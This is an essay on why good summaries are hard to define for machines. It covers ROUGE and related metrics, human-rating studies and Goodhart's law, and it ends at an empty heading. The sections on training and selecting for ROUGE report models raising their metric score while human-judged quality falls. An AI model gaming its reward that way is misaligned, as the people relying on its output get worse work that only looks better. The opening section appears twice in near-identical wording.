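# Why good summaries, reading comprehension and good writing are hard to define for a machine

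## What a summary is for and what a metric would have to capture

In automatic summarisation, a computer program produces a short text that keeps what matters in a longer one. Since the late 1950s, researchers have had to work out both how to produce summaries and how to tell whether they are any good. People can usually tell a good summary from a bad one when they see both, but a program that learns to summarise needs a more explicit measure of quality, and no formula has yet provided one reliably. Tests of reading comprehension and judgements of good writing have much the same problem. Summaries are the easier starting point because anyone can check them against the source text.

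A language model learns by adjusting its internal numbers to raise or lower a quantity called its objective function. A metric is a rule that scores a text without asking a person each time. Many metrics for summaries compare the summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE, a family of such metrics, counts the words and word sequences that the two share. Two important properties of a summary are faithfulness, which is whether the source supports everything in it, and coverage, which is how much of the source's important content it contains. A metric is always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and optimizing for it can raise the score without giving people more of what they want.

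The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that monetary measures lost their link with inflation once central banks made them targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces how his remark became Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Training a model on a metric makes that metric a target.

### Five obstacles

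Here is an invented passage, with an invented reference summary and three invented candidates.

> The city council voted on Tuesday to delay the closure of Hill Street library until June, after residents collected 4,000 signatures. Councillors said the savings would be found elsewhere but did not say where.

- Reference: "The council delayed closing Hill Street library until June after a petition."
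- Candidate A: "Residents' signatures won the library a reprieve until June."
- Candidate B: "The council delayed closing Hill Street library until June after a fire."
- Candidate C: "Petition a after June until library Street Hill closing delayed council the."

Most readers would accept A, reject B after seeing the passage, and not bother with C. A metric has to match the judgments readers would make on texts nobody has looked at, which is hard for five reasons.

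Good summaries of the same text can differ in almost every word. Candidate A and the reference describe the same event but share few words beyond those for the library and the month. People's wording varies even when the text is very short. In *Query-based sentence fusion is better defined and leads to more preferred results* (Krahmer, Marsi and van Pelt, 2008), Dutch speakers merged two related sentences into one that kept only the shared information. Of 550 merged sentences, only 73 were duplicates. A difference in wording between a summary and the reference is therefore weak evidence that the summary has a fault.

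What is important in a text depends on who is reading it and why. A resident wants to know whether the library will be open in May. A finance officer needs the second sentence of the passage, because the council has given up a saving without naming a replacement. For her, both the reference and Candidate A are poor summaries, though neither omits anything the resident cares about. When nobody specifies a reader, people disagree widely about what is important. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked five people per article to summarise news stories and highlight the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged 16.59 sentences, and three or more of the five people agreed on an average of only 0.627 sentences per article.

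People disagree about what a summary should keep even when the source is only two sentences long. In *Generic Sentence Fusion is an Ill-Defined Summarization Task*, Daumé and Marcu (2004) asked people to combine two sentences into one that held the important information. They then compared which facts each writer kept, using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. Pairs of writers, including the original professional abstractor, scored between 0.18 and 0.47. Daumé and Marcu treat anything under 0.6 as little or no agreement.

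A single wrong word can outweigh all the right ones. Candidate B differs from the reference in one word out of twelve, but that word adds a fire that never happened. Kryściński and colleagues give a real example, in which a model of their time summarized a news story about a teacher who tackled a teenage gunman at his school. The model wrote that the teacher opened fire. The sentence reads smoothly but accuses the wrong man of a shooting. An error like this barely changes the score of a metric that averages over words.

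Such errors become more dangerous when a model trains against the metric. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the metric further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between goal and metric is distributed. The strong form is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that huge discrepancies are rare but not negligibly rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop earlier work's simplifying assumption of independence and still find a heavy-tailed case of over-optimisation, meaning training past the point where true quality begins to fall. Neither result is specific to summaries, but Candidate B, which is nearly perfect by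 word count and would seriously harm a reader who believed it, is plausibly an example of these rare, huge discrepancies.

Covering more of a passage usually makes a summary longer. The passage has 34 words and the reference has 12. Adding "and has not said how it will replace the savings" would help the finance officer but nearly double the reference's length. Copying out the whole passage would cover everything, but it would not be a summary. "The council made a decision about a library" is short and faithful but useless. In a 2020 account of its work on summarisation, OpenAI observed that people balance brevity and coverage differently and that the preferable length depends on the summary's purpose.

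Coherence is a property of the whole text. Candidate C obviously lacks it, since it contains every word of the reference but loses the meaning. The following pair of sentences fails more subtly: "Residents collected 4,000 signatures. They did not say where." Each sentence is grammatical, and each is true if "they" means the councillors, but together they mean that the residents did not say where they collected the signatures. A check that goes sentence by sentence could pass both. In *Automatic summarising*, a review of the field, Karen Spärck Jones (2007) writes that it is easier to devise questions about local flaws than about the whole text, and that coherence can be apparent rather than real, as when a pronoun has a plausible but incorrect referent.

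### Purpose, and the reply that a narrower task can be specified

Spärck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in an earlier paper, also titled *Automatic summarising* (1998), that most attempts to judge summaries had not started from what the summaries were for. A summary condenses a source by selecting or generalising what is important in it, and what is important depends on three groups of factors: the input (the kind of text being summarised), the purpose, and the output (the summary's length, form and style). Purpose matters most, in her view, and she divides it into the situation in which people will use the summary, the audience, and the use itself. One reader wants help deciding whether to open the source, another wants a substitute for it, and a third has already read it and wants a reminder. No single summary could serve all of these readers even moderately well, so she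 regards the general-purpose summary as an illusion and concludes that nobody can evaluate summaries properly without knowing their purpose.

She argues that even asking a summary only to reflect its source involves a claim about audience, because it assumes that the summary's readers know as much as the source's own readers did. She also criticizes the two standard tests. Checking a summary against the source for key concepts requires an agreed way of identifying those concepts, which is the ability being tested. Checking it against a human summary assumes that the human one is the best standard. She considers both tests useful only as rough preliminary tools. Her advice had limited effect. *Summarization with Graphical Elements* (2022) reports that researchers still often overlooked a summary's purpose.

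Even if one accepts the argument, one can fix the purpose in advance and write rules for that narrower task. There is decent evidence that narrowing helps. When Kryściński and colleagues gave their summarisers three questions that the summary had to answer, the number of sentences on which three or more of them agreed rose from 0.627 to 1.392 per article. When Krahmer and colleagues showed people a question before they merged two sentences, duplicate results rose from 73 to 189 out of 550, and a separate group of readers preferred the question-based versions as answers.

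It helps only so far, though. For *ASPECTNEWS* (2021), five annotators per article picked out the sentences relevant to one stated aspect of a news story. All five chose the same sentence in only 6.8% of cases, and in pilot studies annotators were often unsure how relevant a sentence had to be to include it. Asking for one sentence that keeps all the information in two originals, without repetition, removes the question of importance altogether. *Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation* (2023) recommends this task because it is strictly defined, but it can be strictly defined because nobody has to choose what to leave out, and that choice is most of a summariser's work. Even then, the wording can vary. In the experiment by Krahmer and colleagues, only 109 of 550 such sentences were duplicates.

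*GUMSum* (2023) is a more serious attempt to keep the task recognisable and still pin it down. It is a collection of human-written summaries for 213 English documents in 12 genres, from news to fiction to video blogs, all written to seven guidelines. A summary must

1. be one sentence of at most 380 characters;
2. aim to replace reading the text;
3. give the participants, time, place and manner of events;
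4. be a full sentence and not a fragment;
5. omit distracting information;
6. add nothing that is absent from the text, even if it is almost certainly true;
7. avoid synonyms for the text's own words.

A summary of the library passage that follows these rules would read something like: "On Tuesday the city council voted to delay the closure of Hill Street library until June, after residents collected 4,000 signatures." Candidate B rightly fails. Candidate A also fails, because "reprieve" replaces the passage's wording and "won" adds a cause when the passage gives only a sequence. If the rules are applied strictly, even the reference fails because it uses the word "petition".

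That makes summaries easier to check, and readers still liked the results. Twelve linguistics students compared the human summaries of 24 documents with the output of several systems of the time, including GPT-3, and preferred the human-written ones 83% of the time. In 79% of cases they also judged the human summary the best substitute for the text, though they had the full text in front of them, so this didn't test whether the summary could replace it. Two people following the same guidelines still wrote rather different sentences, scoring 38.9 out of 100 on the version of ROUGE that counts shared single words. The rules also left room for dispute. One student objected to "she" for a video blogger who had not stated her pronouns, and another to "Washington" without "DC".

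The narrowing gives up some style, since the students who preferred another summary mentioned that the human ones were less pleasant to read. It also gives up honest paraphrase of the kind in Candidate A, and every purpose except replacing the text. Perhaps it gives up longer sources too, since the documents each had fewer than 1,900 words and punctuation marks, and it is an open question whether one sentence could summarize a long report. The most awkward problem is that the fifth rule still requires a judgment about importance. The missing money is probably "distracting information" for the resident, but it is the news for the finance officer. So the GUMSum guidelines seem to me more a partial application of Spärck Jones's advice than a refutation of it, because they choose one purpose but leave the reader vague.

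## What a summary is for and what a metric would have to capture

Automatic summarisation is the production, by a computer program, of a short text that keeps what matters in a longer one. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1950s, and they have always had to work out both how to produce summaries and how to tell whether they are any good. People can usually tell a good summary from a bad one when they see both. Training a program to summarise requires a more explicit standard, and no formula has yet provided a reliable one. Tests of reading comprehension and judgements of good writing have much the same problem. Summaries are the easier place to start because anyone can check a summary against its source text.

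A language model learns by adjusting its internal numbers to raise or lower some quantity, called its objective function. A metric is a rule that scores a text without asking a person each time. Many metrics for summaries need a reference summary, written by a person, to compare against. ROUGE, for example, is a family of metrics that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with the reference. Two properties matter throughout: faithfulness, which is whether the source supports everything in the summary, and coverage, which is how much of the source's important content the summary contains. A metric is always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and optimizing for it can raise the score without producing more of what they want.

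The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that monetary measures lost their link with inflation once central banks made them targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces how his remark became Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Training a model on a metric makes that metric a target.

### Five obstacles

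Here is an invented passage, with an invented reference summary and three invented candidates.

> The city council voted on Tuesday to delay the closure of Hill Street library until June, after residents collected 4,000 signatures. Councillors said the savings would be found elsewhere but did not say where.

- Reference: "The council delayed closing Hill Street library until June after a petition."
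- Candidate A: "Residents' signatures won the library a reprieve until June."
- Candidate B: "The council delayed closing Hill Street library until June after a fire."
- Candidate C (the reference's words in reverse order): "Petition a after June until library Street Hill closing delayed council the."

Most readers would accept A, reject B once they had seen the passage, and not bother with C. A metric has to match these judgments on texts that nobody has looked at, which is hard for five reasons.

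Good summaries of the same text can differ in almost every word, so differing from a reference in wording is weak evidence that a summary is faulty. Candidate A and the reference report the same event but share little beyond the library and the month. Wording varies like this even when the text is very short. Krahmer, Marsi and van Pelt (2008), in *Query-based sentence fusion is better defined and leads to more preferred results*, had Dutch speakers merge two related sentences into one that kept only the shared information. Of 550 merged sentences, only 73 were duplicates.

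What counts as important depends on the reader and their task. A resident wants to know whether the library will be open in May. A finance officer needs the second sentence of the passage, because the council has given up a saving without naming a replacement, so for her both the reference and Candidate A are poor summaries. When nobody specifies a reader, people disagree widely about what is important. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked five people per article to summarise news stories and highlight the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged 16.59 sentences, and three or more of the five people agreed on an average of only 0.627 sentences per article.

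People can disagree about which information is important even when the source is only two sentences long. In *Generic Sentence Fusion is an Ill-Defined Summarization Task*, Daumé and Marcu (2004) asked people to combine two sentences into one that kept the important information. They then compared which facts each writer kept, using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. Pairwise scores among three of these writers and the professional who had written the original abstract ranged from 0.18 to 0.47. Daumé and Marcu treat anything under 0.6 as little or no agreement.

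A single wrong word in a summary can outweigh all the right ones. Candidate B differs from the reference in only one word out of twelve, but that word adds a fire that never happened. Kryściński and colleagues give a real example from a model of their time. A news story described a teacher who tackled a teenage gunman at his school, and the model's summary, though fluent, said that the teacher had opened fire. An error like this barely lowers the score on a metric that averages over words.

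Such errors become more dangerous when a model is trained to score well on the metric. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and metric. Long tails, where huge discrepancies are rare but not negligibly rare, favour the strong form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops earlier work's simplifying assumption of independence and still shows a heavy-tailed case of over-optimisation, meaning training past the point where true quality begins to fall. Neither result is specific to summaries, but a text like Candidate B, which is nearly perfect by word count and would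 badly mislead anyone who believed it, is plausibly an example of the huge discrepancies in the tail.

Covering more of a passage makes a summary longer. The passage has 34 words and the reference has 12. Adding "and has not said how it will replace the savings" would serve the finance officer but nearly double the length. Copying out the whole passage would cover everything but would not summarise it. "The council made a decision about a library" is short and faithful but too vague to be useful. People balance brevity and coverage differently, and the preferable length depends on the summary's purpose, as OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, observed in a 2020 account of its work on summarisation.

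Coherence is a property of the whole text, not of individual sentences. Candidate C is an obvious failure because it contains every word of the reference but loses the meaning. A subtler example is "Residents collected 4,000 signatures. They did not say where." Each sentence is grammatical, and each is true if "they" means the councillors. Read together, though, they say that the residents did not reveal where they collected the signatures. A sentence-by-sentence check could pass both. In *Automatic summarising*, a review of the field, Karen Spärck Jones (2007) points out that it is easier to devise questions about local flaws than about the whole text, and that a text can seem coherent when it isn't, as when a pronoun has a plausible but incorrect referent.

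### Purpose, and the reply that a narrower task can be specified

Spärck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought that most attempts to judge summaries had taken the wrong approach. She set out her argument in an earlier paper, also titled *Automatic summarising* (1998). A summary condenses a source by selecting or generalising what is important in it, but what is important depends on more than the source. She lists three groups of factors: the input (what kind of text the source is), the purpose, and the output (the summary's coverage, format and style). She considers purpose the most important, and divides it into the situation in which people will use the summary, the audience, and the use itself. One reader wants a preview of a text, another a substitute for it, and a third, who has already read it, a reminder. No single summary could serve all of them even moderately well, so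 she regards the general-purpose summary as an illusion and concludes that nobody can evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for.

She argues that even asking only that a summary reflect its source involves a claim about audience, because it assumes that the summary's readers know as much as the source's own readers did. She also objects to the two standard tests. Checking a summary against the source for key concepts presupposes an agreed way of identifying them, which is the ability being tested, and checking it against a human summary presupposes that the human one is the best standard. She considers both tests useful only as rough preliminary tools. Her advice had limited effect, since *Summarization with Graphical Elements* (2022) still describes purpose as often overlooked.

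Someone who accepts this argument can still fix a summary's purpose in advance and write rules for that narrower task. There is decent evidence that narrowing the task helps. When Kryściński and colleagues gave their summarisers three questions that the summary had to answer, the number of sentences on which three or more agreed rose from 0.627 to 1.392 per article. When Krahmer and colleagues showed people a question before they merged two sentences, duplicates rose from 73 to 189 out of 550, and a separate group of readers preferred the question-based versions as answers.

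Narrowing the task helps only so far. For *ASPECTNEWS* (2021), five annotators per article picked out sentences relevant to one stated aspect of the story. Of the sentences that at least one annotator picked, only 6.8% were picked by all five, and pilot studies showed that annotators were often unsure where the cutoff for inclusion lay. A more drastic narrowing removes the question of importance altogether, by asking for one sentence that keeps all the information in two originals without repetition. *Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation* (2023) favours this task because it is strictly defined, but it is strictly defined because it removes the choice of what to leave out, which is most of what a summariser does. Even then, people can word the sentence differently, and in the experiment by Krahmer and colleagues only 109 of 550 such sentences were duplicates.

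*GUMSum* (2023) is a more serious attempt to keep the task recognisable and still pin it down. It is a collection of human-written summaries for 213 English documents in 12 genres, from news to fiction to video blogs, with seven guidelines for the writers. A summary must

1. be one sentence of at most 380 characters;
2. aim to replace reading the text;
3. give the participants, time, place and manner of events;
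4. be a full sentence and not a fragment;
5. omit distracting information;
6. add nothing that is absent from the text, even if it is almost certainly true;
7. avoid synonyms for the text's own words.

For the library passage, these rules produce a summary like this: "On Tuesday the city council voted to delay the closure of Hill Street library until June, after residents collected 4,000 signatures." Candidate B fails, as it should. Candidate A also fails, because "reprieve" replaces the passage's wording and "won" implies a cause where the passage gives only the order of events. Strictly applied, the rules reject even the reference summary because it uses the word "petition".

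That makes summaries easier to check, and people did not dislike the results. Twelve linguistics students compared the human summaries of 24 documents with the output of several systems of the period, including GPT-3, and preferred the human-written ones 83% of the time. In 79% of cases they also judged the human summary the best substitute for the text. They could see the full text, so this was their opinion, not a test of whether the summary could replace it. Two people following the same guidelines still wrote rather different sentences, and their summaries scored an average of 38.9 out of 100 on the version of ROUGE that counts single words. The rules also left room for dispute. One student objected to "she" for a video blogger who had not stated any pronouns, and another to "Washington" without "DC".

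The narrowing has drawbacks. Some students who preferred another summary found the human one less pleasant to read. The guidelines exclude honest paraphrase of the kind in Candidate A, and every purpose except replacing the text. They may not suit longer sources either, since the documents ran to fewer than 1,900 words each and it is an open question whether one sentence could summarize a long report. Most awkwardly, the rule against distracting information still requires a judgment about importance, because the missing money is probably a distraction for the resident but is the news for the finance officer. The *GUMSum* guidelines are therefore closer to a partial application of Spärck Jones's advice than a refutation of it, since they choose a use but leave the reader vague.

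### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The remark that nobody can define a good summary may mean that there is no fact about which of two summaries is better. The disagreement over what to keep supports this claim mainly for summaries with no stated reader, since people agree more when they have a question to answer. Even without a question, judgement is not arbitrary. In Daumé and Marcu's study, three judges ranked twelve versions of each merged sentence and consistently placed the ones people had written for the experiment above the machine-made ones. This evidence is limited, though, because Daumé and Marcu suspect that the judges, having no shared sense of what mattered, fell back on grammar, and because the professional's sentence came out slightly below a baseline that copied the longer of the two originals.

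A different claim is that quality has a definition that nobody can write down. In an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, the author Brian Christian wondered how one would represent a summary numerically, then described a 2017 experiment with a simulated robot doing backflips. Hardly anyone could specify a backflip in terms of torque and momentum, but anyone would recognise one. This idea underlies training on human preferences, and OpenAI gave it as a reason for choosing summarisation in 2020, saying that a good summary is "difficult to capture without human input". Summaries are harder to judge than backflips, though, because the resident and the finance officer would agree about a backflip but not about a summary.

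Or a definition may exist in plain words but be impractical to test at the scale that training requires. Spärck Jones imagines a service that sends librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. A summary is good if librarians make the same decisions from the summary alone as they would from the full review. Testing this would take careful sampling of independent decisions, quite possibly a large study, and some way of allowing for the effect of price. The finance officer's test is also easy to state. A summary passes if she doesn't have to ask where the money is coming from. But OpenAI's 2020 training procedure needed a score for each of a million attempts at a summary. Nobody can run her test that many times, so developers train on a measure that is easier to compute.

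## Scoring a summary by its overlap with a human-written one

Overlap with a reference summary is easy to compute. Chin-Yew Lin (2004) presented ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which became the default score in summarisation research.

### How ROUGE counts

ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Researchers call a run of n words an n-gram, so both are versions of ROUGE-N. If M is the number of n-grams that a candidate summary shares with the reference, then

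- recall = M ÷ the number of n-grams in the reference;
- precision = M ÷ the number of n-grams in the candidate;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two, so a summary scores well only if both are high. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length of that series replaces M, and the divisors are the word counts of the two texts.

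An example from Lin's slides shows why ROUGE needs a separate version for word order. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share the word "police" and the pair "the gunman" with the reference, so they get the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L scores the first higher because it keeps three of the reference's four words in order, while the second keeps two.

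Lin compared ROUGE-N to BLEU, a metric for machine translation, but BLEU is based on precision and ROUGE on recall. Recall suits summaries because it measures how much of what a person thought worth including also appears in the program's summary. It is only reliable when every summary has the same length limit, such as the 75 characters of one task from 2004. Without a limit, copying the whole library passage gets a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.67, against 0.42 for Candidate A. The passage's F1 is lower than Candidate A's, 0.35 against 0.48, because only 8 of its 34 words match the reference. Researchers whose systems write summaries of no fixed length therefore usually report F1.

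Candidate A has nine words, and five of them ("the", "library", "a", "until" and "June") are also among the reference's twelve. That makes its precision 5/9, its recall 5/12 and its F1 0.48. The only pair of neighbouring words it shares is "until June". The same arithmetic for all three candidates gives these F1 scores:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (faithful paraphrase) | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
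| B (false, adds a fire) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| C (reference in reverse order) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

All three versions of ROUGE score Candidate B, which is false, far above Candidate A, which is true. A scores badly because good summaries differ in wording, and B scores well because a wrong word lowers the score no more than any other mismatch, however much harm it does. Candidate C gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because counting single words ignores their order. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L take order into account, but mostly within sentences. Swapping two sentences breaks very few word pairs, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that ROUGE is largely insensitive to shuffled sentences.

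Overlap scoring also doesn't account for the reader's purpose. A summary that adds "and has not said how it will replace the savings" to the reference gives the finance officer what she needs. But its ROUGE-1 score is 0.71, well below Candidate B's, because the ten added words match nothing in the reference.

Using several references helps with differences in wording, since one of the writers might have chosen "reprieve". Lin found that more references brought ROUGE closer to human judgements, but that one was enough for the metric to be useful. Most later datasets have only one reference. More references would do little to lower Candidate B's score, because it would still match the original reference in eleven of twelve words.

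### Matching meaning instead of words

BERTScore compares the meanings of words, so "reprieve" can earn partial credit for its similarity to "delayed". It uses BERT, a language model that turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers reflecting how the word is used in that context. Words used in similar ways get similar lists. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) describes BERTScore as matching each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. Averaging these similarities over the reference's words gives recall, averaging them over the candidate's words gives precision, and F1 combines the two as before.

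MoverScore, a related metric, measures how far the meanings in one text would have to move to match those in the other. Learned metrics are trained on human ratings. One of them, S3, uses ROUGE and several other scores to predict the ratings that people gave to summaries in earlier evaluations.

The score is still an average over words. Eleven of Candidate B's twelve words still have a near-perfect match, and "fire" is paired with the most similar word available, so the score stays high. Similarity of use is also a poor guide to truth, since words with opposite meanings, such as "rose" and "fell", often appear in the same kinds of sentence. The summary is also still compared with one person's choice of what to include. If the reference leaves out the missing money, a summary that mentions it gets little credit for doing so, however well the program matches words.

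### How well the scores match expert ratings

Fabbri and colleagues tested these metrics on 16 models' summaries of 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories paired with short summaries from the two outlets' websites. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarisation scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence, consistency (their word for faithfulness), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the selection of important content). The crowd workers' scores were almost uncorrelated with the experts'. Agreement among the experts was also low at first, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see one another's scores.

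Fabbri and colleagues then checked whether each metric ranked the models as the experts did. They gave the metrics a generous 11 references per article. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the metric and the experts order the same way minus the share they order differently. Tau runs from −1 to 1. A tau of 0.4 means the metric and the experts agree on about 70% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

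| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| MoverScore | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| S3 (one of two versions) | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| chrF (shared strings of characters) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
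| Length of summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

With so few models to rank, small differences in this table mean little. Still, the table offers little support for matching meanings. BERTScore barely beats ROUGE-1 on relevance and does worse on everything else. The best metric for relevance is chrF, a 2015 machine translation metric that compares strings of characters and ignores their meaning. Most of the metrics do worst on coherence, as one would expect from methods that match pieces of text and ignore how one sentence follows from another.

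Fabbri and colleagues suggest that ROUGE's respectable correlations with consistency may arise because most of these models copied heavily from the article. A copied sentence is nearly always faithful, and it also tends to share longer word sequences with a reference. The average length of the copied stretches had a correlation of 0.65 with consistency, higher than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2. If this explanation is right, ROUGE should become a less reliable guide to consistency once models start to paraphrase.

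These are also rankings of whole systems, and a metric can rank systems fairly well while being nearly useless on single summaries. Suppose ROUGE is typically wrong by 10 points on any one summary, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Averaged over 100 summaries, the random errors mostly cancel, and the typical error shrinks to about 1 point (10 divided by the square root of 100). A comparison of two individual summaries has no averaging to reduce the error. Human ratings have the same weakness. Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which inconsistent judges hardly affected the ranking of systems but made the ranking of individual summaries unstable.

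This matters for training because a model trained on a metric learns from the scores of individual summaries. Averaging over many articles does not remove a consistent bias either. If one system always paraphrases and another always copies the reference's house style, ROUGE will consistently undervalue the system that paraphrases.

### When the reference is the weak part

Overlap with a reference is a useful measure only if the reference is a good summary, and in CNN/DailyMail it often isn't. Bommasani and Cardie (2020), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets*, describe the dataset's summaries as lists of highlight bullet points joined end to end. On the website, those highlights appear under a headline, so they don't need to say what the story is about. One Daily Mail story in the collection is about a Dutch firm that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. Its reference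 summary explains what the robots are made of and who created them, but doesn't mention the firm or the event.

Labellers working for Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI rated a very crude summary, just the article's first three sentences, above the human-written reference, by an average of 6.23 to 5.54 out of 7. Much of the gap came from length, since the copied sentences were about 50% longer. After a statistical adjustment to equal length, they scored 5.68, still slightly ahead.

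The researchers suspected a mistake and went through a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, labellers had preferred the copied sentences by three points or more. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, ten contained information that was not in the article, and some did both. They concluded that their labellers had been reasonable.

Fabbri and colleagues' experts came to a similar view, rating the first three sentences at 4.16 for coherence and the references at 3.26. They also marked the references down for consistency, because some included links and teasers for other stories. A summary that scored 1.00 on every version of ROUGE would have the same faults.

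By 2020, models trained on these references were getting higher ratings than the references. For *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020), crowd workers scored summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles on relevance, readability and creativity. Summaries by BART, a model first trained on a large amount of other text, averaged 3.10 out of 4, against 2.81 for the human-written references. SummEval gave some reason to doubt crowd ratings, but these agree with the judgments of the experts and the OpenAI labellers.

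GPT-3 widened the gap between ROUGE scores and readers' preferences. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems on recent CNN and BBC stories, 100 from each outlet. One was a version of GPT-3 given only an instruction to summarise the article in a set number of sentences. Another, BRIO, was trained on the standard datasets and had the best published results on them. For each outlet, 60 people read summaries of five articles each and picked the best and worst. The study gave them no definition of quality and asked them only to choose what they would like to see while browsing the web.

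Human evaluators overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries, even though these scored about 7 points lower on ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those of the earlier leading models. Researchers already distrusted small differences in ROUGE, but they had regarded gaps of 5 points or more as a fair guide to human preference.

The style of the reference summaries explains much of this. BRIO had learned to imitate it, so on CNN stories it copied heavily from the article's opening and included many names and figures. GPT-3 covered more of the story in less detail. For the BBC stories, BRIO's training set used the first sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source. When BRIO was given complete articles, about 30% of its summaries were obviously defective, including one that consisted of a photo credit. Goyal and colleagues repaired these by hand before the comparison, so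 the readers judged BRIO without those defects.

Length may account for some of the preference for GPT-3, whose sentences averaged 27.7 words on BBC stories, compared with 20.2 for BRIO's. *DecipherPref* (2023) reports that people tend to favour longer news summaries. Even so, ROUGE was a poor guide to what readers chose. *DecipherPref* also concludes that researchers can no longer assume, without asking people, that a system's output is worse than the reference.

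### Training and selecting for ROUGE

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used ROUGE to train a network as well as to score its summaries. They trained the same kind of network on CNN/DailyMail in different ways. The usual way is to teach the network to predict each next word of the reference. Another is to have it write two summaries of an article, one by always taking the most probable word and one by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. If the random summary gets the higher ROUGE score, training makes its words more probable, and if it gets the lower score, less probable. Over many articles, the network learns to do whatever raises its ROUGE score.

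Training on ROUGE alone gave a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16, up from 38.30 with word prediction alone. But human readers placed the summaries trained on ROUGE alone at the low end for readability and relevance, as *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) recounts. Paulus and colleagues had seen that the metric could be gamed, and they also trained a model on a weighted mix of the two objectives, reasoning that word prediction would keep the language natural. The mixed model scored 39.87 and its summaries were more readable. Their abstract mentions both the record score of 41.16 and the gain in readability, but these results came from different models.

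Two later systems suggest that whether ROUGE does harm as a reward depends on how much freedom the model has to optimize for it. The model in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept the mixed objective and added rewards for including key phrases and for following logically from the reference. Crowd workers found its summaries more relevant and readable than those of the earlier Pointer Generator model, and the SummEval experts also rated them slightly higher on all four qualities.

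The system in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used a ROUGE-L reward only to choose which sentences of the article to keep, and left the rewriting to a separate network. Crowd workers preferred this system to the Pointer Generator too, but the SummEval experts rated it lower for coherence, at 2.38 against 3.29 for the Pointer Generator and 4.16 for the article's first three sentences. Its ROUGE-L score was the highest of the three, at 38.1 against 36.0 for the Pointer Generator and 36.1 for the first three sentences. Rewriting sentences one at a time plausibly produces sentences that are respectable individually but don't belong together, and ROUGE-L does little to penalize that.

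Stiennon and colleagues ran a cleaner test of optimizing for ROUGE, because it involved no further training. They took a model that had learned to imitate the summaries people write of their own posts on Reddit, a discussion site, and had it write many summaries of the same post. A program then kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Having more summaries to choose from, up to 2,048, meant optimizing more strongly for ROUGE. As the number grew, labellers at first liked the selected summaries better, but quality soon peaked and then declined. When the program instead used the score of a reward model, trained on human comparisons to predict which summary people would prefer, quality peaked later and substantially higher.

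The same researchers measured how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary a labeller preferred, out of two by the same model. It did so 57.7% and 56.9% of the time for two models that had learned by imitation, but only 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, for a better model trained on human preferences. Some of that fall probably comes from harder comparisons, since labellers also agreed with one another less on the better model's summaries (60.4%, with a wide margin of error, compared with about 70% for the other two). But other methods still beat chance on those pairs. The reward model's choice matched the labeller's 62.3% of the time, and choosing the longer summary matched it 55.8% of the time.

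### What ROUGE is still good for

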